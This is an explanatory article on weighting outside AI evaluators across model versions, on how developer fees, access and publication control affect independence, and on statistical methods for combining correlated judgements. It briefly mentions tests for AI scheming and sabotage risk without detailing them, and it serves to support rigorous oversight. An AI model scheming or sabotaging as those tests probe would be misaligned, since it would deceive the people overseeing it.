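# How to weight evaluators who follow an AI system across versions, and what changes when the developer pays them

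## Evaluators, model versions and who pays

AI evaluation means testing an AI system, or checking its developer's claims about it, to learn what the system can do and what harm it could cause. Developers do most of this work in-house, but they also bring in outside evaluators, people or organisations not on their staff. They usually report the results in a system card, a document published with a new model. Some outside evaluators return for each new version, meaning each release or internal checkpoint that someone judges separately. An evaluator who has followed a system through many versions knows things about it that a newcomer does not, but may also have grown used to it, or may need the developer's money or goodwill for the next round.

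In an invented case, a developer releases the sixth version of its model, and two outside evaluators measure how often the model helps with cyberattacks that it ought to refuse. One evaluator tested all five earlier versions, and the developer pays it a fee each time. It reports a failure rate of 4%, up from 2% for the fifth version, and calls the risk low. The other has never tested this developer's models and is funded by a charitable grant. It reports 9% and calls the risk moderate. A hospital that wants to build on the model has both reports and must decide how much weight to give each.

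### Two claims in one report

The veteran's report contains two claims, either of which could be wrong while the other is right. "The risk is low" is a level judgement, which places one version on a scale. "Up from 2%" is a change judgement, which compares one version with an earlier one.

Suppose the true failure rates, which the hospital never learns, were 6% for the fifth version and 8% for the sixth (these numbers are also invented). The veteran's estimates were then four points too low both times, perhaps because its attack prompts are too mild. An error that an evaluator repeats in the same direction from version to version is a persistent bias. It makes the veteran's level judgement wrong but leaves its change judgement exactly right, because the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The newcomer's estimate was one point too high. If a rerun with fresh prompts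 would have given a different result, that error is noise, which varies from one judgement to the next and averages out over many. The newcomer is therefore the better guide to the sixth version's failure rate, but its estimate can't show whether the system is getting worse.

Subtracting the veteran's bias only works if that bias stays constant. If the developer trained the sixth version on prompts much like the veteran's, or the veteran softened its scoring, the subtraction gives a wrong answer that looks precise. One evaluation is also too few to tell whether the newcomer's error is noise or the start of a persistent bias.

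The veteran has tenure because it evaluated five earlier versions. It has a track record only if later incidents or better tests showed which of its verdicts were correct, and in AI that check often never happens. A third evaluator that also reports 4% adds little evidence if it borrowed the veteran's prompts, because the two will then tend to make the same mistakes. Overlap is this correlation between evaluators' errors, and it can come from shared tests, data, funders or access. Tenure, track record and overlap all affect the weight of a judgement, which is how far it should move a reader's belief compared with the other judgements available.

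The veteran's five reports should still carry some weight for a new version, because a reader learns mostly about the veteran from them, and that knowledge stays useful after an update. For the findings themselves, it seems right that, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a finding should apply to the specific version examined, and evaluators need to reassess when the developer updates the model.

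### What lies behind a verdict

A finding of "low risk" can rest on different kinds of work, the most familiar being a test score. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* names two scores that outsiders supply: the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit), which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, and the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Scores work well for judging change between versions, provided the test stays the same. A second party can also rerun the test to replicate the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, reports that replication often turns up coding errors, biased scoring, or results that swing when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

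Evaluators also provide expert opinion. A biologist might judge whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of textbook microbiology. Experts may also probe the model with methods they choose themselves.

Evaluators also review the developer's own safety argument. They start from a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" and trace it back to the evidence. They look for circular reasoning, and for places where the developer found no sign of danger but wrote as if it had shown there was none. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that conclusions vary with the reviewer's expertise, and that the documents describe safeguards as designed, which may differ from how they run.

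Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong, makes a slightly different distinction, between generating facts (running a test) and analysing evidence (judging what a set of facts implies). He doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both, since the skills differ. He classifies the evaluator Apollo Research's tests for scheming (roughly, a model covertly pursuing its own goals) as fact generation, and METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as analysis.

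He also asks whether a conclusion depends on facts that the published report leaves out. If an evaluator publishes its prompts and scores, a sceptic can rerun the prompts, check the scores and largely ignore who paid. If the evaluator writes only that private evidence looked fine, the reader has to rely mostly on the evaluator's reputation and incentives. Tenure and payment therefore matter most when weighting reports that rely on private evidence.

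### Who evaluates, and on whose money

| Evaluator | Usual source of money | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Salaries from the developer | Management's consent to publish |
| Contractor | Fees from the developer | Access, and the next contract |
| Donation-funded nonprofit | Foundations and individual donors | Unreleased models, often free computing credits |
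| Government institute | Taxes | Unreleased models |
| Academic | University salaries and research grants | Model access, often free credits |
| Public voting site, where visitors compare models' answers | No single pattern: grants, investors or fees from developers | Models to put to the vote |

The developer's own team knows the system best but is the least free to embarrass the company. There are few outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a handful of specialised private ones, among them METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Voting sites differ from all of these because their users pick the answer they prefer, which measures appeal and will rarely reveal a dangerous capability.

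In practice, the rows overlap. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with some of an employee's access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own money. Two evaluators could therefore hold much the same position inside Anthropic, with one paid by the company and the other funded independently.

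In Kalkar and colleagues' account, a developer either invites an outside evaluator in or commissions and pays one, and it controls the terms either way. Payment can create a conflict of interest, but an unpaid invitation can still come with limits on what the evaluator reports. If this account is right, the absence of a fee is not enough to show that an evaluator was independent.

### Four sides of independence

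An evaluator's independence has at least four aspects, and an evaluator can be strong on one and weak on another.

The obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer is money, which includes both the fee for the evaluation (developer-paid evaluation, in the strict sense) and any other business between them. Accenture, for example, ran a joint business group with Anthropic before it became an evaluator, and a reader who asked only about the evaluation fee would miss that. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

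Access is a less visible influence than payment and probably affects more evaluators. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, and a source told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators who rely on voluntary access "have to stay on their good side". METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR quotes its disclosure that work with nonpublic models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

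Poor access does a second kind of damage, which has nothing to do with courtesy: the evaluator simply learns less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time. More of each should reduce missed dangers, and false alarms too. Time is often very short:

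- Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues report.
- SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and got four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Developers also offer access to only a narrow part of the system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. (Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in that argument.) Access to older models also matters for anyone who follows a system across versions. Charnock and colleagues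 stress continued access to the same model after newer ones replace it, because others need it to replicate a result. It would also let the veteran in the invented case run this year's harder prompts on last year's model and compare both versions on the same prompts.

Personal and career ties are the third side. METR has disclosed, again through NPR, that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the needed expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. That is a fair point, so a rule against all such ties would exclude many competent evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked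 for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. Such ties could bias a verdict towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance.

The last aspect is control of publication. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists several arrangements. In the least restrictive, evaluators test the released model on their own and publish without approval. In a more restrictive one, they publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. In the most restrictive, OpenAI prints excerpts in its system card and has the final say on what goes in.

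Two failures become possible here: suppression, where someone softens, redacts or drops an adverse finding, and selection, where the developer chooses which evaluator, version or result the public sees. Selection is harder to spot because every published verdict may be honest.

### What independent scrutiny requires

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) try to set out checkable conditions for independence. They call an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies infrastructure such as computing power and model access. This autonomy is the first of three necessary conditions. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and its institution must last long enough to continue the assessments.

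They then ask whether an evaluator can choose its targets without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue its work across model releases, and test adversarially without risking its access. None of these questions is about personal ties, so the scheme covers three of the four sides above.

The paper usefully splits power over an evaluation into design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access. It codes both for twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, using public documents. A philanthropic grant counted as the evaluator's own resource for the funded period, because no provider could withdraw it at will, while credits from a provider counted as partial control.

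Evaluators who controlled the design of their evaluations but did not fully control the infrastructure were rated no higher than "partial" for independence. Uhura, a benchmark for African languages, received that rating because its team designed the benchmark but tested commercial models partly on free credits from OpenAI. Only two projects were rated "high": Sunbird AI in Uganda, which had a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti, which used its institutions' own hardware.

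Adan and colleagues say the link they found across twelve cases is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They call the result a documented pattern, not a statistical one. For frontier models, a more serious limitation is that none of the twelve projects documented access to a model before release or to the internals of a proprietary one. The sample therefore contains no evaluator that was both highly independent and close to an unreleased system, which is the combination a reader would most like to see.

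They also found the same split in three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes, mostly from rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya contributed new test tasks on fraud and phishing to one exercise, but neither Kenya nor Canada has any documented runs. The documents don't show whether the two countries chose that role.

The continuity condition directly affects how long evaluators can follow a system. All twelve African projects ran on grants, credits or coordination windows that expire. An evaluator in that position may do excellent work on one version and be gone by the next, so the evaluators who follow a system longest will tend to be those with lasting funding and access, both of which a developer can supply.

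### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

The broadest evidence on funding comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and traces each one to the organization behind it and that organization's funders. The list has 519 evaluations, or about seven per card. Of these, 68% were internal to the developer, which leaves roughly 166 from outside.

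The same few outside evaluators assessed models from different developers, and some developers funded the evaluators who helped assess their models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supported the evaluators, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

That comparison with chance rules out a random distribution of funders, but it does not show that any funder changed a verdict. Funding in a young field with few interested donors would probably look concentrated whatever the donors wanted. The finding matters more for interpreting agreement between evaluators. When two evaluators approve the same model, a reader may be treating their opinions as independent even though they share a funder. This problem applies as much to evaluators funded by donations as to contractors.

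The method has gaps, which mostly hide evaluators' dependence on developers. The researchers could trace only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so there could be more developer-funded evaluations than they found. Because the count starts from system cards, it also omits any outside evaluation that the developer chose not to cite. Many such evaluations exist, at least on related subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, drew on 248 third-party sources alongside 186 of the developers' own release reports. The 68% is therefore the internal share of the evaluations that developers cite, and the internal share of all evaluations could be quite different. The method also counts an afternoon's benchmark run the same as a month of expert probing, so it gives little indication of which evaluations affected a release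 decision.

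## How to weight repeated and overlapping judgements

To weight evaluators, a reader needs some idea of how wrong each one is likely to be, and in what way. A simple model splits every judgement into three parts:

judgement = true value + persistent bias + noise

Suppose evaluators score the risk of an AI system from 0 to 100. The scores and error sizes in this example are invented, here and below. The reader doesn't know any particular evaluator's bias, but expects biases to average zero across evaluators, with a standard deviation (SD) of 6 points. The SD is roughly the typical distance from the average. Each judgement also has independent noise with an SD of 4 points. The arithmetic is the same whether the bias comes from mild attack prompts, a lenient scoring rule or a fee from the developer.

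The calculations use the variance, which is the SD squared, because the variances of independent errors add. Bias contributes 36 and noise contributes 16.

| Judgement | Error variance | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Level of one version, by any evaluator | 36 + 16 = 52 | 7.2 |
| Change between two versions, same evaluator for both | 16 + 16 = 32 | 5.7 |
| Change between two versions, a different evaluator for each | 52 + 52 = 104 | 10.2 |

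When the same evaluator scores both versions, its bias cancels out of the difference between the scores and only the random error in each score remains, whereas the biases of two different evaluators don't cancel. A veteran is therefore no better than a newcomer at judging how risky a single version is, but much better at detecting whether the latest version is riskier than the last.

That advantage shrinks if the bias drifts between versions, because the variance of the drift adds to the 32. A drift variance of 36 brings the total to 68, which leaves some of the advantage. A drift variance of 72 brings it to 104, and the veteran then measures change no better than two strangers would. The drift variance reaches 72 if the evaluator in effect draws a new bias for each version, since 36 + 36 = 72. Some drift is likely over several versions, because evaluators have good reasons to change tests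 that have become too easy for newer models.

### Weights from error variance

Suppose two evaluators have independent errors with variances V₁ and V₂, and a reader gives the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w. The weighted average has an error variance of

w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂

The variance of the weighted average is smallest when wV₁ = (1 − w)V₂, which gives w = V₂ / (V₁ + V₂). So each evaluator's weight should be proportional to 1 divided by their error variance. This holds for any number of independent evaluators. Two evaluators with no known history both have a variance of 52, so each gets half the weight, and their average has a variance of 26.

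The weights depend on what is being estimated. Suppose the veteran has judged both versions, while one newcomer judged the old version and another judged the new one. For the change between versions, the veteran's estimate has a variance of 32 and the estimate from the two newcomers has a variance of 104, so the veteran's estimate gets 104/136, or 76%, of the weight. For the level of the new version, the veteran and the newcomer who judged it each get half the weight.

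### What a track record adds

An evaluator that has tested many versions has averaged out at most the noise in its judgements, not its bias. If it tested a single version ten times, the average of the ten scores would have a variance of 36 + 16/10 = 37.6, where 36 is the variance from bias and 16 is the variance from noise in one test. Even a thousand tests would not bring the total below 36. Testing ten different versions doesn't let the reader work out the bias either, because each new version adds one judgement and one more unknown true value.

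Things change if the true values later become known. The reader can then subtract the true value from the veteran's old score and see an actual error, which is bias plus noise. Several such errors together give an estimate of the bias. Before seeing any of them, the reader's uncertainty about the bias has a variance of 36. Each known error adds 1/16 to the inverse of that variance, so after four of them the variance is

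1 / (1/36 + 4/16) = 3.6

The veteran's next judgement still contains fresh noise, so its level variance is 3.6 + 16 = 19.6, down from 52. The veteran now gets 52 / (19.6 + 52), or about 73%, of the weight when paired with a newcomer.

| Past versions with known true values | Remaining bias variance | Level variance | Veteran's weight against a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 52 | 50% |
| 1 | 11.1 | 27.1 | 66% |
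| 2 | 6.5 | 22.5 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 73% |
| 8 | 1.9 | 17.9 | 74% |

The first known outcome accounts for most of the increase in the veteran's weight. That weight can never exceed about 76%, because the veteran's noise remains however well the reader knows its bias.

Suppose the veteran's errors on four earlier versions were −15, −6, −12 and −7, an average of −10. Part of that average could be bad luck, so the model estimates the bias at 90% of it, or −9. The veteran scores the new version at 30, which the reader corrects to 39, and a newcomer scores it at 45. With weights of 73% for the veteran and 27% for the newcomer, the combined estimate is 40.6, compared with 37.5 for a plain average of the raw scores. Correcting the bias has a larger effect than the weighting. The correction alone raises the plain average to 42, and the unequal weights then lower it to 40.6.

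The veteran's 73% weight is somewhat too high. The calculation assumes that the reader already knows the SDs of 6 and 4, and four outcomes are far too few to estimate them. It also assumes that the bias stayed constant, but a good record with a test that has since been replaced may be worth very little. If the veteran rewrote its test after the fourth version, and this added a shift with a variance of 36, its level variance would be 19.6 + 36 = 55.6, slightly higher than the newcomer's.

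Other evaluators can partly substitute for known outcomes. Suppose four other, unrelated evaluators each scored one of the four earlier versions. Each gap between the veteran's score and the other evaluator's score contains the veteran's bias, plus other errors with a variance of 16 + 52 = 68. Four such gaps would cut the veteran's level variance to about 27.5, but only if the other evaluators don't make the same mistakes as the veteran.

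### Evaluators who share errors

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with overlapping errors is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. Suppose J evaluators each have an error variance of V, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ (rho), where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The average of their judgements has a variance of V[1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J. The average of n independent evaluators has a variance of V/n. Setting the two equal gives

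n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.47, independent evaluators. Ten are worth 1.56. Adding more can never raise the total above 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.67 here. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

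In the running example, a correlation of 0.6 means that 31.2 of the total variance of 52 comes from a common source, perhaps a set of attack prompts that all five evaluators borrowed. The average of their judgements has a variance of 35.4, compared with 10.4 if they were independent. Adding evaluators reduces the rest of the variance but not the 31.2. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes this as a penalty that stays constant as the number of experts grows.

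Shared bias harms judgements of how much risk has changed less than judgements of its level, and can even help them. If one of these evaluators judges the old version and another judges the new one, the shared part of their bias cancels, as long as it is the same for both versions. The variance of the change is then 104 − 2 × 31.2 = 41.6, not much above the 32 for a single evaluator who judges both. Evaluators who use the same test can therefore take over from one another with little loss of precision about the change, but their agreement is weak evidence about the level of risk.

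*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures on how strongly experts' judgements correlate in practice. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. However, Clemen and Winkler's formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, which can be much lower, because two experts' judgements will also correlate if both are right.

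Broomell and Budescu also model why experts' judgements correlate. The correlation rises when the pieces of information they use overlap, which matters most, and when they give those pieces similar importance. Noise lowers the correlation, so a careless evaluator can look more independent than a careful one. Low correlation with the others is therefore a reason to trust an evaluator only if the evaluator is also reasonably accurate.

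The best recent measurements of error correlation come from LLM judges, which are large language models that grade or compare texts in place of a person. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLM judges from seven model families 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, the judges had to decide whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on roughly 0.02% of such items.

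Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three frontier models from three providers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a group of six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but the three frontier models from different providers reached 93.3%. A panel can therefore hold more independent evidence, as measured by its effective number of judges, and still be less accurate.

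Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 items and tested whether the judges favoured the better answers by more than chance. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when the test counted every vote as separate evidence, and in 52% when it counted each item once. But for mathematics questions, the two tests disagreed in at most 2% of samples.

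These figures do not carry over directly to organisations such as METR or Apollo Research, because LLM judges grade short texts, while people can investigate. But outside evaluators also share tests, funders and limits on access, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly their errors correlate. Until someone does, a reader should probably count three evaluators who used the same test as between one and two independent evaluators.

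### Cooke's classical model

The error model above needs numbers for each evaluator's accuracy. Roger Cooke's classical model gets them by testing experts on questions with known answers. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method that scores experts' performance before combining their views, but warn that it is demanding to run.

1. The analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the analyst knows them already or will learn them later. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined used 7 to 17 such questions each.
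2. Each expert gives three numbers for every question, such that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of lying below them. The numbers create four intervals, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
3. The analyst calculates a score for statistical accuracy. This is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would miss that pattern by at least as much as this expert did. If seven of ten true values fell outside an expert's 90% ranges, the score would be tiny, since the chance of that many misses is about nine in a million.
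4. The analyst also scores how informative each expert is. Narrower ranges score higher. Without this second score, an expert could do well with ranges so wide that they are useless.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives zero weight to any expert whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. The standard version chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score.
6. Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions with these weights, including for the questions whose answers nobody knows.

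In an invented example, expert A scores 0.40 for accuracy and 1.5 for information, B scores 0.10 and 2.0, and C scores 0.00001 and 3.0. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. C is confident but wrong and falls below the cutoff, so A gets 75% of the weight, B gets 25% and C gets none.

In step 6 the analyst averages the distributions because averaging the end points of the ranges can give a range that no expert considers likely. For example, if one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives a range from 5 to 6.

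Accuracy affects the weights most because experts differ so much on it. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports on 33 studies in which the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Fewer than a third of the individual experts in those studies were statistically accurate.

Unlike the error model, the classical model never corrects an expert's answers, even for persistent bias. A veteran who scored every version 10 points too low and gave narrow ranges would lose most or all of their weight under the classical model, whereas the error model would add 9 points to the veteran's scores and keep using them. Correction makes better use of a bias that stays constant, but it produces large errors when the bias shifts. The classical model also scores each expert separately, so two experts who share a blind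 spot can both receive high weights if the calibration questions miss it.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, when tested on the same questions that set the weights. This is weak evidence, because a method tuned to a set of questions should do well on them. A fair test would use the questions the experts were hired to answer, but the correct answers to those rarely become known, and AI evaluators' verdicts are similarly hard to check. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test the weighted panel on the rest.

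Early tests of this kind were discouraging. According to Colson and Cooke's review, Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to more of the old studies. With 28 studies, performance weights were significantly better, but with 40 the advantage was no longer significant. In both analyses, performance weights did worse on new questions than on the questions used to set them.

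*A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that estimates of skill and correlation contain errors. With little past data, the harm from those errors can exceed the benefit of weighting, so that a simple average is more accurate.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's score, so the expert gets extra weight on that same question. With only about ten questions, a single removal can change the weights a lot. Colson and Cooke also point out large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software. Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against that software.

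Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about 1 in 1,000. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the collection to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), and performance weights won in 42 of them.

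The score multiplies accuracy by information, and performance weights won because their ranges were much narrower. On new questions, the mean accuracy score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5, so neither is bad.) A reader who mainly fears a bad surprise might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights. With ten calibration questions, each test used only two, so the measure of accuracy is coarse.

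Performance weighting does more than narrow the ranges. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier exhaustive test by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted panel's median than to the equally weighted panel's in 74% of predictions. The size of the gain is less impressive. Cooke and colleagues compared both methods with a plain average of the experts' best guesses, apparently on the same questions that set the weights. The plain average's typical error was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted ones. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, and performance weighting added a further 13% or so.

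Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were just luck. They randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel, so that each "expert" became a mixture of several. The real panels had better top experts and a wider spread of performance than the scrambled ones, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. So experts who do well on some questions tend to do well on others in the same session, but the test doesn't show that skill lasts for years.

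Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of the favourable studies, which is a reason for some caution. But the data are public, and another group wrote the code for the tests. On balance, the reply to the critics holds up, and performance weights usually score better than equal weights on new questions. The size of the improvement depends mostly on how accurate the best expert is. Performance weights typically scored about 2.1 times as high as equal weights in panels where the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, and about 1.2 times as high in other panels.

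An AI evaluator with two or three checked verdicts has far fewer than the 7 to 17 answers in these studies. It makes sense to start with equal weights for such evaluators and change them only when the known errors are large and all in the same direction. Evaluators could build a longer record by predicting ranges for results that will soon be known, such as the failure rate in an upcoming larger test.

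### Error rates without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, tackled a harder case, in which nobody ever learns the right answers. Their example was medical records, where several observers may classify the same patient's condition. The idea is that an observer who often disagrees with the others is probably making more mistakes.

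For each observer, the method estimates how often that observer gives each answer when some other answer is true. It usually starts from the majority vote as a first guess at the truth, and then repeats two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, sets out:

- Use the current guesses at the true answers to estimate each observer's error rates.
- Use those error rates to work out how probable each answer is for every case.

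The method repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose three evaluators label conversations with an AI system as harmful or safe (the numbers are again invented). Their current estimated error rates are 5% for A and 30% each for B and C, and half of all conversations are harmful. A calls one conversation harmful, while B and C call it safe. The odds that it is harmful are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)², or about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%, so A's label outweighs the other two. In the next round, the method counts this conversation as 78% harmful when it re-estimates everyone's error rates, which makes A look a little better and B and C a little worse.

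This method is attractive for AI evaluation, where true answers are scarce. But it needs many cases that several evaluators have all judged, so it suits labels on thousands of conversations better than overall verdicts on five versions of a model.

The more serious problem is that the method assumes evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose five evaluators label 100 conversations. All five correctly label the 50 that are plainly harmful and the 30 that are plainly safe. The other 20 contain a subtle attack. Three evaluators miss all 20 because they use the same keyword filter, while the other two catch every one.

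The majority vote labels the 20 conversations safe. When the method estimates error rates from those labels, the three evaluators with the faulty filter appear to be perfect. The two who were right appear to have raised false alarms on 20 of 50 safe conversations, an error rate of 40%. The next step therefore relies entirely on the three, so the labels stay the same, and further rounds don't correct them.

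Dawid and Skene's method goes wrong because independent observers would rarely make the same mistake 20 times, so it treats the agreement as a sign of accuracy. Kohli's panel of LLM judges had a milder version of the problem. On the main dataset, the method was right 70.7% of the time, against 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On the other two datasets, and on a separate task where the judges chose the better of two answers, it was between 0.1 points worse and 0.8 points better. Even weights based on each judge's measured accuracy reached only 72.2% on the main dataset, because they don't remove the judges' shared errors.

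The labels alone can't reveal a mistake that most of the evaluators make, so somebody has to check a sample of cases by other means. In the invented case, carefully reviewing ten of the disputed conversations would expose the filter. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set like this to measure shared errors and to decide how to combine votes. When they used 100 human-labelled examples to choose between voting methods on each of eight other datasets, they chose a plain majority vote every time.

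## How payment changes what a verdict tells you

The error model in the previous section treats a fee like any other source of bias, as a number of points that a reader could estimate and subtract. That works for a paid evaluator who scores every version a little too kindly, but not for one who leaves a serious problem out of the report, because the reader then has no score to correct.

### Three routes from payment to error

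When someone suppresses a finding, the evaluator's own records will be more critical than the published report. The gap should be widest where the developer can edit the report or end the contract, and narrower where the evaluator has a firm right to publish.

If the developer publishes only the most favorable of several honest reports, checking the evaluator's records won't expose the selection, because the published report matches them. A public list of every evaluation the developer commissioned would expose it.

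An evaluator may also favour the client without noticing. It might read an ambiguous transcript as harmless, or stop probing once the results look good. Its private notes would contain the same bias as its report, so neither a right to publish nor a public list would help. The bias should be small where a fixed script does the scoring and larger where the verdict depends on judgement. Someone with no stake in the outcome should reach harsher conclusions from the same material.

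### What a pass is worth

These routes also affect how much a verdict should change a reader's belief. Suppose that 80% of versions are safe, and that an unpaid evaluator passes 95% of safe versions and 20% of unsafe ones. (All numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) Out of 1,000 versions, it passes 760 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones. A pass therefore raises the reader's belief that a version is safe from 80% to 760/800, or 95%. The evaluator reports problems in the remaining 40 safe versions and 160 unsafe ones, so a version with an adverse finding has a 160/200, or 80%, chance of being unsafe.

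A paid evaluator has the same skill but turns half of its adverse findings into passes. That moves 20 safe and 80 unsafe versions into the passes, which now total 780 safe and 120 unsafe. A pass therefore raises the probability that a version is safe only to 780/900, or about 87%. Adverse findings keep their full weight because suppression removes the same share of true alarms as of false ones. Those that remain cover 20 safe and 80 unsafe versions, so an adverse finding still means an 80% chance that the version is unsafe.

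If the evaluator suppresses a share s of its adverse findings, a pass multiplies the odds that a version is safe by

(0.95 + 0.05s) / (0.20 + 0.80s)

This is 4.75 with no suppression, about 1.6 when s is one half, and 1 when the evaluator suppresses everything. A pass from an evaluator who never reports problems is not evidence of safety or danger.

Suppressing an evaluator's criticism can also lose the developer sales. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2020) start their theory of persuasion from the point that people won't believe an institution's good news unless it can also deliver bad news. A hospital that must be 90% confident a model is safe would buy it after a pass from the unpaid evaluator, but not after a pass from the paid one. If all its customers understood this, a developer would want its evaluator to be free to criticise. Suppressing criticism benefits the developer when enough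 customers don't know about it, or know and don't adjust.

Sometimes the evaluator stays silent instead of issuing a false pass. A version that passes then still has a 95% chance of being safe, but 80 of the 100 versions without a verdict are unsafe. A reader can infer this risk from a missing verdict only if they know that an evaluation took place.

As an example of selection, suppose the developer hires three honest evaluators whose errors are independent, and publishes one pass if it gets any. At least one evaluator will pass almost every safe version and 49% of unsafe ones, so the published pass raises a reader's belief that the version is safe to 89%. As an example of unconscious leaning, suppose the evaluator decides doubtful cases in the client's favor, and so passes 98% of safe versions and 35% of unsafe ones.

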